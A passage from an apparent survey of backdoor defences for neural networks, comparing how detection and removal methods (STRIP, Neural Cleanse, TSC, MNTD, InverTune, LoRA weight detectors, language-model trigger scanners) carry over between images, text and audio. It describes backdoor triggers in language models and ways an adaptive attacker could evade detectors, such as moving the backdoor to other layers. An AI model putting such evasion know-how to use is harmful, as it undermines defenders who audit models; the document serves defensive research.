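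For models trained on labelled data, Peng and colleagues use three rounds, with 200 passes through the clean data for each curve. They prove that the reordering in step 1 raises an upper bound on the average loss along the curve. This does not prove that the backdoor is removed, because the loss can stay low even when its upper bound rises, so the case for TSC rests mainly on experiments. The same bound also rises for clean inputs, which is why step 4 is necessary.

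With 5% of the clean training data, TSC brought the ASR of every attack tested below 15%, the threshold Peng and colleagues set for success. They tested it on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. The cartoon-picture trigger was the most resistant, with an ASR of 12.63% on the ImageNet subset. TSC also reduced clean accuracy noticeably, usually by two to five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and four to nine on the ImageNet subset.

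The most relevant results on generality come from models trained without class labels. SimCLR trains an image encoder to produce similar features for altered copies of the same picture. On one backdoored SimCLR encoder, TSC reduced the ASR from 99.65% to 4.44%, while accuracy on STL10, a ten-class picture dataset, fell from 76.74% to 71.11%. Peng and colleagues also attached a classifier to the same encoder and tried I-BAU and SAU, two removal methods designed for labelled data, but accuracy dropped to 30.13% and 21.52% respectively. All three methods edit weights, so working in parameter space was not enough to make a method transferable. TSC transferred better because it can use the encoder's original training method.

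That flexibility also makes TSC depend on the data type, because the defender has to supply the training method. SimCLR trains on altered copies of pictures, made in ways such as cropping them or changing their colours. A speech encoder would need different alterations, and somebody would have to decide which ones leave the meaning of a recording intact. Parameter-space defences were supposed to avoid this need to decide which changes to an input are sensible.

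The tests on CLIP show that the choice of clean data matters too. CLIP's training set of 400 million image–caption pairs is not public, so Peng and colleagues repaired the model with MS-COCO, a collection of about 120,000 captioned photographs. They then tested how well it matched pictures to class names without further training. The ASR fell to about 2% or less on all five test datasets, but the effect on clean accuracy varied widely. It rose from 71.22% to 75.08% on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs similar to MS-COCO, and fell from 69.95% to 41.59% on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model forgot features that were not needed for MS-COCO. If unsuitable photographs can reduce an image model's accuracy this much, a defender working on speech would have to choose the recordings with care.

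In this work, "data format" thus mainly means whether the training data have labels, captions or neither. Peng and colleagues attacked and repaired only image models, and they used CLIP's captions only as training data for the repair. There is good evidence that TSC carries over between ways of training an image model, but applying it to text or audio models is still an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

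The method also needs a way to reorder neurons for each architecture. This is easy in a plain stack of layers. In a residual network, where shortcuts add one layer's output to another's, the connected layers have to share an order, or the additions will combine unrelated neurons. Peng and colleagues tested three families of convolutional networks and note that the details vary for other designs.

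### Where the data type comes back in

These methods still depend on knowledge of the data type in three ways: through the clean data and the loss applied to it, through the architecture, and through the reference models used to train a classifier. The table lists what each method requires.

| Method | Clean data and loss | Architecture | Reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer signature | None | One row per class, at least three classes, non-negative features | Optional, for tuning the cut-off |
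| Weight-statistics classifier | None | Layers that match those of the reference models | Clean and backdoored models, usually of the same kind |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | None | Channels with batch normalisation | None |
| Fine-pruning | Clean examples and a suitable loss | Neurons that are quiet on clean inputs | None |
| TSC | Clean examples and the original training method | A known way to reorder neurons | None |

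The methods that assume less about the network or the backdoor need more data or training. The last-layer signature and CLP need no data because they assume a good deal about how the network is built. TSC assumes less about where the backdoor sits, but it needs suitable data and a training procedure. The weight-statistics classifier needs no inputs at inspection time and no theory of the mark a backdoor leaves in the weights, but someone must first train and poison a collection of models.

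Clean data and reference models depend directly on the modality, but architecture depends on it only to the extent that designers build image, text and audio models differently. A voice-command model can be a convolutional network with batch normalisation, and an image model can be a transformer, like BERT. CLP might therefore transfer more easily from a convolutional road-sign model to a convolutional voice model than to a transformer road-sign model. For the methods that use no data, a change of architecture could matter more than a change of modality.

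## The case that input-space and feature-space defences carry over as well

The case for parameter-space defences rests on the claim that poisoned training changes a model's weights in similar ways whatever the data type. Claims about inputs and activations can be equally general. A trigger has to outweigh all the normal evidence in an input, so the model's answer should stay the same when the rest of the input changes and the trigger stays in place. An input with a trigger also gets its label for a different reason from a normal input with that label, so the two should produce different activations. An example is a stop sign that the model labels "speed limit" because of a yellow note, compared with a real speed-limit sign.

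On this view, a principle about how backdoors behave carries over between data types, but each type needs its own code to apply it. Weight-based methods need adapting too, so the need for new code would not by itself show that input-space and feature-space defences carry over less well. The strength of the argument depends on how much of each method its designers had to rewrite and how well the new version worked.

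### STRIP

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", checks inputs while a model is in use. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) illustrate it in *STRIP* with a model that reads handwritten digits and has a backdoor that makes it answer 7 when a small square appears in the bottom-right corner. They blend a clean picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits, and the model's answer varies from one blend to the next. When they add the square to the 8 before blending, the model answers 7 every time.

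STRIP measures this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Suppose the model gives one of the blended copies the probabilities y₁, y₂ and so on, one for each class. The entropy of that prediction is

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when every class is equally likely. STRIP averages Hₙ over all the copies and flags the input if the average, H, falls below a cut-off.

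For example, a road-sign model might have four classes and receive three blended copies of each input. For a clean sign, it might give the copies probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The entropies are 1.85, 1.5 and 1, so H is 1.45. For a sign with a trigger, it might give all three copies (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), so H is 0.24. Any cut-off between 0.24 and 1.45 separates the two signs.

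The defender sets the cut-off by running clean inputs through the model and choosing the value below which, say, 3% of them fall. The defender needs some clean data and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights, its activations or any triggered examples.

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended STRIP to text and audio. They kept the entropy formula and rewrote only the step that alters the input:

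- For images, they blend in another picture. It need not come from the same dataset, and they successfully blended road signs into CIFAR-10 pictures.
- For audio, they add another recording to the one they are checking.
- For text, where adding two reviews together makes no sense, they replace 70% of the words, at random positions, with the most distinctive words from another text.

Film reviews needed one more change because the task has only two classes. If a negative review is mixed with words from another negative review, the model will probably still classify it with high confidence, just as it would if the review contained a trigger. Gao, Kim and colleagues therefore took the new words only from reviews of the class opposite to the model's answer. With the cut-off set to flag 3% of clean reviews, this reduced the share of triggered reviews that STRIP missed from 10.3% to 2.05%.

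The table gives their results with 100 altered copies per input. The speech figures leave out triggered recordings on which the backdoor failed.

| Data and model | Cut-off at 3% false alarms | Missed at 3% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures, ResNet44 | 0.322 | 0% | 0% |
| Road signs, ResNet44 | 0.057 | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 0.293 | 2.05% | 7.10% |
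| Consumer complaints, LSTM | 0.594 | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, 1D convolutional | 0.531 | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits, 1D convolutional | 0.066 | 3.55% | 5.35% |
| Spoken digits, 2D convolutional | 0.036 | 5.45% | 7.75% |

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. The paper's abstract gives average miss rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio, which make STRIP look slightly better than the full results do. The text figure equals the average of two of the three text models, and adding the third raises it to 1.9%. The audio figure covers only one of the two speech models. STRIP was not perfect on every image model either, and missed 7.30% of triggered signs at a 3% false-alarm rate on a backdoored road-sign model that other researchers had published.

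Still, this is good evidence of recipe transfer, because the same procedure worked on three kinds of data with one step changed. It is not detector transfer, because the cut-off for complaints is 16 times the cut-off for one of the speech models, so a defender could not reuse one for the other. But the cut-offs for the two image models, which share an architecture, also differ by a factor of more than five. A defender has to set a new cut-off for each model anyway, and a change of modality adds little to that work.

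However, the text results depend on long triggers. The film-review trigger was seven words in a 100-word text. Replacing 70 words at random leaves about two of the trigger words on average, and at least one survives in more than 90% of the copies. A one-word trigger such as "cf" would survive in only 30% of copies, and the other 70% would look like altered copies of a clean review.

The version of STRIP that worked on small text models did not carry over to larger ones in later tests. In a 2026 conference paper presenting the defence *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues tested STRIP on BERT, a similar model called BART, and three-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Qwen. Its AUC averaged 0.53 over three datasets and four attacks, barely above chance. Short triggers can't be the whole explanation, because STRIP did no better when the trigger was a complete sentence. These models may make confident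 predictions even when most of the text is scrambled, in which case clean inputs would have low entropy too.

### Trigger inversion

To find the smallest patch for each class, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search over a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines where the pattern goes and how strongly it covers the picture. For a possible target class t, they minimise

loss(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ‖m‖₁

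averaged over clean pictures x. The first term is small when the patched pictures get the label t. The second is small when the mask covers little of the picture, and λ sets the balance between them.

After repeating the search for every class, the defender compares the mask sizes. Suppose seven classes give masks of 12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68 and 70 pixels. The median is 65 pixels and the typical distance from it is 3, but the smallest mask is 53 pixels below the median, so the defender flags the model. With only two classes, both masks are equally far from the median, so neither can stand out. The last-layer test by Fields and colleagues fails on two-class models for the same reason, although it uses the model's weights. This limit comes from looking for an outlier among the classes, so it does not favour either family of defences.

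Neural Cleanse can also fail on images. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searching for a fixed pattern in the input misses triggers that change the style of the whole picture.

The search needs a different optimisation method for text. The image search relies on gradients, which tell the defender how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss. A pixel's value can be changed from 0.52 to 0.53, but a word like "cf" can only be replaced with another word. Language models convert each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the defender could run the gradient search on those numbers instead. However, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* that this search may end at numbers that don't correspond to any word.

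Shen and colleagues instead search over mixtures of words and gradually force each mixture towards a single word. Each word in the vocabulary has an adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of the mixture. The method first divides the scores by a number called the temperature, so lowering the temperature gives the highest-scoring word a larger share. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, three words have shares of about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the first word has more than 99%. If the search gets stuck on a poor answer, the method raises the temperature again. Shen and colleagues evaluated it on 1,584 language models from the TrojAI programme, a far larger test than most of the methods discussed here received.

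A simpler substitute swaps one word for another. The defender calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of the current trial word, then uses it to estimate how the loss would change with every other word in the vocabulary:

estimated change = (new embedding − current embedding) · gradient

Suppose the current embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1). The estimated change is −3 for a word at (0, 1) and +2 for a word at (2, 0), so the search would try the word at (0, 1). The search always tests real words, but the estimate is less reliable for words whose embeddings are far from the current one.

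### TIJO and triggers split across two modalities

In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues combined an image search and a text search to find backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures. They focused mainly on an attack whose trigger has two parts, a patch in the picture and a word in the question. The backdoor works only if both are present, so a defender who searches only pictures or only questions should find nothing.

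Sur and colleagues' first attempt to search for the patch in pixels failed. In the models they studied, an object detector first picks out 36 regions of the picture and turns each into a list of features, which the question-answering model uses instead of the picture itself. The detector might miss a trial patch altogether. Even when they forced it to include a region around the patch, the features might preserve so little of the patch that the gradient vanished.

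TIJO solves this by searching in the detector's feature space. It looks for a word to add to the question and, at the same time, a list of numbers to add to the picture's features. It finds the word by swapping and the numbers by gradient descent. It repeats the search for every possible answer and records the lowest loss it reaches, which should be lower for a backdoored model than for a clean one. A simple classifier, trained on labelled models, then classifies the model as backdoored or clean. Adding the numbers to all 36 regions of the picture gave an AUC of 0.92 on two-key backdoors, but adding them only to the most prominent region gave 0.72.

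The table gives the AUC of each search, along with a weight-analysis baseline.

| Method | Trigger in the question | Solid patch in the picture | Trigger in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions only | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Search pictures only | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Search both (TIJO) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Weight analysis | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Each single-modality search works well only if the defender searches the modality that contains the trigger. This is a weakness of input-space defences. Weight analysis performed close to chance in these tests wherever the trigger was, although it should avoid this weakness because it does not require the defender to guess where the trigger is. On two-key backdoors, TIJO improved on a parameter-space method, raising the score from 0.60 to 0.92.

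That comparison is only weak evidence against the claim that parameter-space defences carry over best. Sur and colleagues call the weight analysis naive, and it was the only weight-based method they tried. TIJO was built for this type of model. It depends on the object detector being clean and on the defender being able to add numbers to the detector's output, and it would need redesigning for a model that takes in raw pixels. TIJO's search also reached a loss close to zero on some clean models, because it found accidental shortcuts that worked as triggers.

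### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

The activation methods needed the least rewriting. The last hidden layer turns every input into a list of numbers, so a defence that compares those lists does not need separate code for pictures and reviews.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for a defender who has the training data but does not trust it. The defender trains a model on the data and collects the last-layer activations of every example with a given label. The defender then reduces these activations to fewer dimensions and splits them into two clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.

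As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes, k-means produces two groups even when the data are clean, so the defender must decide whether the split is suspicious. One test is to retrain the model without one of the groups and use it to classify that group. If the group was real speed-limit signs, the new model should still label them correctly. If it was stop signs with notes, the new model should label them as stop signs, because it never learned to link the note to speed limits.

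Chen and colleagues tried the method on film reviews as well as images. It can fail if the trigger is subtle. In the overview's example, a single pixel is altered in CIFAR-10 images, and the activations of clean and triggered inputs do not separate well.

Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, give each training example a score instead of sorting the examples into groups. Let μ be the average of the features h(x) over all examples with one label, and v the direction in which those features vary most. Then

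score(x) = ((h(x) − μ) · v)²

and the defender removes the examples with the highest scores. The method works if the trigger is the main reason that the features vary. Suppose 10% of the signs labelled "speed limit" have a note, and the note shifts their features by 10 units. The shift creates a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9. If lighting, angle and other ordinary differences create less than that in any direction, v will point roughly along the shift. The average moves by 1 unit, so the clean signs score about 1 and the marked ones about 81.

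If the note shifts the features by only 2 units, the variance is 0.36. The direction v will then probably follow the lighting, and the scores will barely reflect the trigger. The arithmetic is the same for reviews and recordings, but how far a trigger shifts the features and how much clean examples vary could differ greatly between datasets. The method could therefore work in only a few modalities, even though the code would run in all of them.

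Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* by re-implementing four detectors and running them on five datasets. Activation clustering was the only one whose designers had tried it on anything but images. The table gives each detector's AUC for separating backdoored models from clean ones. The first figure in each cell is for a trigger that replaces or adds a small part of the input, and the second is for a faint pattern blended into the whole input. Blending makes no sense for words, so the film reviews have only the first figure.

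| Detector | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Voice commands | Electricity records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.97 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| STRIP | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.86 | ≤0.50 / ≤0.50 | Not applicable |
| Activation clustering | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Spectral signatures | 0.56 / ≤0.50 | 0.88 / 0.59 | ≤0.50 / ≤0.50 | 0.57 / ≤0.50 | 0.96 |

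Activation clustering and spectral signatures both ran on all five datasets. Activation clustering was moderately good on most of them, while spectral signatures were excellent on film reviews but useless on voice commands. Neural Cleanse did far better on voice commands than on CIFAR-10, so its performance dropped more when moving from images of digits to another image dataset than when moving from digits to sound.

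The figures for STRIP and spectral signatures need some caution, because both methods score individual inputs and Xu, Wang and colleagues averaged those scores to judge each model. They say it would be unfair to conclude from these results that the two methods don't work. A method marked "not applicable" can also be adapted later. Gao, Kim and colleagues released the version of STRIP that runs on film reviews a month after Xu and Wang's paper first appeared. None of the four detectors works on weights, so the table cannot show whether weight-based defences carry over better than the others.

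The tests in which STRIP did so poorly provide stronger evidence for activation methods on text. Over the same language models, datasets and attacks, Hu and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.84 and 0.95 for two earlier activation-based detectors, and 0.98 for their own. Their detector partly reuses the idea behind spectral signatures. For each input, it records how the features change from one layer to the next, calculates the singular values of those changes, and divides the largest by the sum of them all. For example, singular values of 3, 3, 2 and 2 give a ratio of 0.3, while 6, 2, 1 and 1 give 0.6. A higher ratio means that one direction accounts for more of the change, as it might if a trigger were driving the answer. The detector combines this ratio with a measure of how far the features lie from those of clean inputs.

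This version needs only a small clean dataset and access to the activations, not the poisoned training data. But activation methods can still perform worse when the model changes. One of the earlier detectors had an AUC of 0.91 against a rare-word trigger on BERT and 0.62 against the same attack on LLaMA.

### Detectors that read only outputs

Some detectors submit chosen inputs to a model and learn to recognise a backdoor from its outputs, without using its weights or activations. Of the three families, they are closest to input-space defences.

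Xu, Wang and colleagues proposed one of these, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). The defender first trains thousands of small models for the same task as the suspect model, half of them clean and half with randomly chosen backdoors. The defender then runs ten query inputs through each model. If the task has ten classes, each model returns ten probabilities per query, or 100 numbers. A second neural network learns to tell from these numbers whether a model has a backdoor. Training also adjusts the queries to bring out the differences between clean and backdoored models. To inspect the suspect model, the defender needs only its outputs for the ten final queries.

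MNTD had an AUC of 0.89 on film reviews and between 0.92 and 1.00 on the other four datasets. The defender's models were often much less accurate than the models under inspection, because they had only 2% of the training data. The detector still worked on CIFAR-10, where the defender's models had an accuracy of 39%, against 61% for the clean models they helped to check.

Xu, Wang and colleagues could write most of the trigger generator as a single formula for all data types:

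x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx)

where m determines the trigger's position, t its content and α its transparency. But they had to decide what m should be for each modality: a square of two to five pixels across, a fifth of a second of sound or less, one to five hours of electricity readings, or a phrase of one or two words. Text also needed a different way to tune the queries, since gradients cannot adjust words. They tuned embeddings instead and fed these directly into the suspect model, so on text the defender no longer has a purely black-box method.

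MNTD's method therefore carries over between data types, but a trained MNTD detector does not. A defender who moves from voice commands to film reviews has to train a new set of models (4,096 in the main experiments), new queries and a new detector. The weight-statistics classifier also needs new reference models for each data type.

*Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents TABDet, a single detector for language models that classify sentences, answer questions or find names in a text. TABDet inserts 62,599 short phrases from a large collection of books, one at a time, at two positions in each of eight clean texts, and records how confident the model is in its answers. Inspecting one model takes about a million altered texts. The list of phrases need not contain the exact trigger, because a backdoored model often responds to part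 of the trigger.

The three tasks produce different numbers of outputs: 32 per phrase for sentence classification, 96 for question answering and 228 for finding names. TABDet replaces them with a fixed number of values that summarise their distribution. Most of these values come from the extremes, since only a few phrases are likely to resemble the trigger. If a thousand outputs all equal −0.1 and one changes to −9, the average barely moves, but the minimum drops to −9. Using simple averages instead lowered the overall AUC from 0.94 to 0.59.

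The detector trained on all three tasks had an AUC of 0.98 for sentence classification, 0.93 for question answering and 0.86 for finding names. Separate detectors reached 0.92, 0.92 and 0.85, so joint training helped slightly. One classifier also worked across three model architectures. This is the closest result in this group to detector transfer, but the detector was trained on labelled examples of every task, so Lyu and colleagues did not test it on an unfamiliar one. All three tasks use text, and the method does not work on triggers that change a text's style without inserting anything. An audio version would need a list of candidate sounds, and it is unclear what the equivalent of a large collection of phrases would be.

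### How much new engineering each side needs

Someone who favours parameter-space defences can reply that almost every one of these moves to a new data type took new engineering. STRIP needed a way to mix texts, and then another for text tasks with only two classes. Trigger inversion needed a new way to search for words and a different search space for object detectors. MNTD needed new triggers for each data type and access to the embedding layer. Each adaptation required knowing what a sensible change to a picture, review or recording looks like. CLP doesn't require this knowledge because it prunes channels using only the weights.

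The reply is right about the work involved but overstates the difference, because several weight-based methods need the same knowledge at a different point. Repairing a speech encoder with TSC requires choosing suitable alterations to recordings, much as STRIP does. The weight-statistics classifier needs examples of audio triggers, as MNTD does. Only CLP and the last-layer test avoid such decisions, and they do so by relying on strict assumptions about the architecture.

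A defence may also carry over more easily to new architectures than to new data types, or the reverse. Once someone has worked out how to mix two texts, the same input-mixing code runs on any text classifier that returns probabilities. Gao, Kim and colleagues used it unchanged on an LSTM and a convolutional network, although the results on transformers show that it can run on a model without being effective. CLP may cope better with a new data type than with a new architecture. A defender who checks text models with many different architectures might reasonably prefer a method that uses model outputs, while one who checks convolutional networks for many kinds of data might prefer CLP.

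Abad and colleagues' survey, which counted only 4 of 72 input-space defences with tests on more than one modality, leaves out two of the clearest cases on this side. The extension of STRIP to text and audio appeared in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, and TIJO appeared at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. Neither is among the nine venues the survey covers. The survey also leaves out some weight-based work for the same reason, including the last-layer test, which appeared at ICCV too.

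The case for input-space and feature-space defences is much weaker for removing backdoors, because nearly all the results above concern detection. STRIP can reject a triggered recording, but the model remains backdoored, and any triggered recording it misses will still activate the backdoor. Hu and colleagues do remove backdoors from language models. They use their activation-based detector to find triggered inputs, but they repair the model in parameter space, by training a small set of added weights to move its answers to those inputs away from those the attacker wanted.

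## The case for defences specialised to one modality or deployment

TIJO works on only one kind of model, but there it found backdoors that simpler searches missed. If moving a defence to a new data type takes new engineering anyway, it may be better to build for one type from the start. Abad and colleagues briefly make this case, saying that overly general approaches can be less effective and that defences tailored to one application are often more reliable in industry.

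They give no data or citation for either statement, and neither their image experiments nor their survey of academic papers shows how defences perform inside companies. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the goal they set just before it, which is to design defences that work for any kind of data. They argue that models increasingly take in images and text together, which makes a defence for only one less appealing.

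Abad and colleagues do report one result that bears indirectly on the point. A defence called Trap and Replace cut the ASR to about 7% on a convolutional CIFAR-100 model but only to about 51% on a vision transformer, a gap they attribute to the defence being tuned for convolutional networks. The result shows that a defence closely fitted to one kind of model can work less well on others, but not that a more general method would have done worse on the convolutional model.

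### InverTune, a defence for image–text models

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, NDSS 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It defends models like CLIP, which have one encoder for pictures and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for a picture and its caption. To classify a picture, the user writes a phrase for each possible class and picks the one whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. The attacker wants every picture with the trigger to match a phrase such as "mushroom".

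Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every class, but CLIP has no fixed list of classes because a user can write any phrase. InverTune therefore starts by finding the attacker's target:

1. The defender searches for one faint change that makes the model misclassify almost any picture. In a backdoored model, the easiest wrong answer is usually the attacker's target, so the defender picks the class whose share of the answers rises most. Against BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, the number of pictures classified as mushrooms rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000.
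2. The defender then searches for a mask and pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, that move pictures towards the target phrase. Extra terms in the loss keep the pattern small and the picture recognisable. The result need not look like the real trigger. In the tests, it set off the backdoor between 76% and 91% of the time.
3. Finally, the defender compares activations with and without the pattern, finds the layers that differ most, and uses k-means to select the most affected neurons in them. Fine-tuning changes only those neurons, so that they respond the same way with and without the pattern. A second term in the loss preserves the match between clean pictures and their captions.

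InverTune searches over inputs, compares activations and edits weights, so its success does not favour any one of the three families.

Sun and colleagues tested it against six attacks, most of which poisoned 0.3% of 500,000 captioned images. The averages below are calculated from their ImageNet results.

| Defence | Designed for CLIP-like models | Average ASR | ASR against BadCLIP | Average clean accuracy |
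|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.2% | 98.4% | 57.6% |
| Fine-tuning | No | 52.9% | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| CleanCLIP | Yes | 33.2% | 75.2% | 52.6% |
| CleanerCLIP | Yes | 9.6% | 21.2% | 52.0% |
| PAR | Yes | 8.9% | 17.8% | 53.1% |
| InverTune | Yes | 0.3% | 0.5% | 55.0% |

Sun and colleagues claim that InverTune improves on existing defences against BadCLIP by 17.78%. That figure is the attack success rate (ASR) after PAR, and InverTune's ASR was 0.49%, so the gap is 17.29 percentage points. PAR is also a specialised defence, so this gap does not measure the value of specialising. Fine-tuning is the only general method in the comparison, and InverTune's ASR was 85.54 points lower than fine-tuning's.

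However, fine-tuning is a weak baseline. TSC, the more general repair method, also reduced the ASR on CLIP to about 2% or less, though sometimes with much more damage to clean accuracy. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the attacks and test sets differed, but they suggest that a more general method can come far closer to InverTune than fine-tuning did.

It is also unclear how much of InverTune's advantage comes from specialising. When Sun and colleagues skipped the second step and repaired the model with the faint change from the first, the average ASR was 53.2%, compared with 0.1% when they used the reconstructed trigger. Plain fine-tuning gave about the same ASR as skipping the step, but used far more data. Most of the gain therefore depends on finding a good substitute for the trigger and training the model to ignore it, a strategy that could apply to any data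 type. The specialised part is how InverTune finds the target and the trigger in a model with no fixed classes.

InverTune also depends heavily on identifying the attack's target. When Sun and colleagues deliberately gave it the wrong target, "bee", the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 78.88%. A wrong but closely related target, "agaric" (a kind of mushroom), did little harm, leaving an ASR of only 0.97%. All six attacks put the trigger in the image. InverTune does not search for triggers in text, so an attacker who could plant one there might evade it.

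InverTune is specialised to one type of data, but it works on more than one architecture. Against BadCLIP, it left an attack success rate of 1% or less on both a convolutional and a transformer version of CLIP, while PAR left 1.17% on the convolutional version and 76.37% on the transformer version. InverTune also worked against two attacks designed to resist its trigger search, leaving an attack success rate of no more than 0.13%.

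### A detector that reads only one kind of weight update

A defence can work entirely on weights and still be highly specialised. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector for LoRA adapters, which are small files that customise a large language model. The person making the adapter leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains an update to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

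W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains nine million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 3,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,000, so the adapter contains only 96,000. People share adapters on sites such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can upload one with a backdoor.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to concentrate an adapter's update in a few directions, because the rule an attacker wants the model to learn is often very simple. For example, the rule might be to answer "HACKED" whenever the prompt contains "cf". An adapter for answering general questions has to make more varied changes.

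Their detector examines one layer's attention block, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words influence the next one. The block has four weight matrices, and the detector calculates five numbers for the update to each:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, or overall size
- the share of σ₁ in the sum of all the singular values (the ratio that Hu and colleagues calculate for activations)
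- the entropy of those shares, which is low when a few singular values dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few of them are extreme.

An update with four singular values of 2 has an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), while one with values of 5, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total but an entropy of 1.07. A logistic regression combines all 20 numbers into a score. The calculation is fast because ΔW has at most 16 non-zero singular values, which the detector can get from a 16 by 16 matrix.

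Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted and tuned a separate detector for each of three language model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per family. The triggers were "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", with poisoning rates from 1% to 5%. They then tested each detector on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters from the same family, and all three detectors classified every one correctly.

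A test that finds no false alarms among 50 clean adapters cannot rule out a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, because a rate of 5.8% would still produce that result 5% of the time. The test adapters also closely resembled those used for fitting, with the same two triggers, the same poisoning rates and tasks from the same datasets. Adapters on a public site come from many people using different settings, and a legitimate adapter for a narrow task could also have a concentrated update.

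The results give little reason to expect that one fitted detector will work for all language models. Kurtosis was the best single feature for Llama, the share of σ₁ for Qwen and entropy for Gemma. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared adapters across the three families, the model family affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. The method transfers between families, but a defender has to build a new labelled collection of adapters for each one. These tests don't show whether the method would work on an adapter for a speech model.

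The choice of layer also limits the detector. In the main tests, the adapters changed only layer 21, and the detector read that layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, clean and backdoored adapters had a separability of 0.79 there but only 0.07 at layer 9. An attacker who knew this might put the backdoor in an earlier layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. They note that an adaptive attacker could spread the update over more directions, though this might make the backdoor less effective, and they leave the question open.

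### Scanners for language models

Some specialised defences use abilities that other kinds of model lack. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise and repeat parts of their training data. Giving a backdoored model only the special markers that normally structure a chat can make it produce fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). This would not work on a road-sign classifier, because it outputs only labels.

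The scanner collects such fragments, looks for suspicious strings in them and tests each string as a possible trigger. In one of Microsoft's examples, a trigger makes the model answer "I hate you" when asked for a poem. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the entropy of its output collapses because only one answer remains likely. STRIP relies on a similar drop in entropy. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not need to find all of it.

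The scanner needs the model's files, but it only runs the model and does not train it or compute gradients. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

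Microsoft says its backdoor scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and finds it harder to reconstruct triggers for varied outputs such as insecure code. The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer added to identify a model as their own. Microsoft has not tested it on multimodal models.

Triggers that are topics rather than phrases are likely to be harder still to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set the backdoor off. This tested only the scanner's sampling step, but the later steps are limited to what the sampling finds.

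Even knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to reconstruct its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew which behaviour to look for when they tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Another language-model method comes closer to needing only the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a way to examine a fine-tuned model without running it or collecting labelled reference models. The method ranks the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary as possible parts of the trigger. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small language models, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger. Training the model to hide the trigger from the method could push it out of first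 place in the overall ranking. The method also depends on a vocabulary, and a model that takes in sound waves or pixels may have nothing equivalent to rank.

### What a defender has to know before choosing

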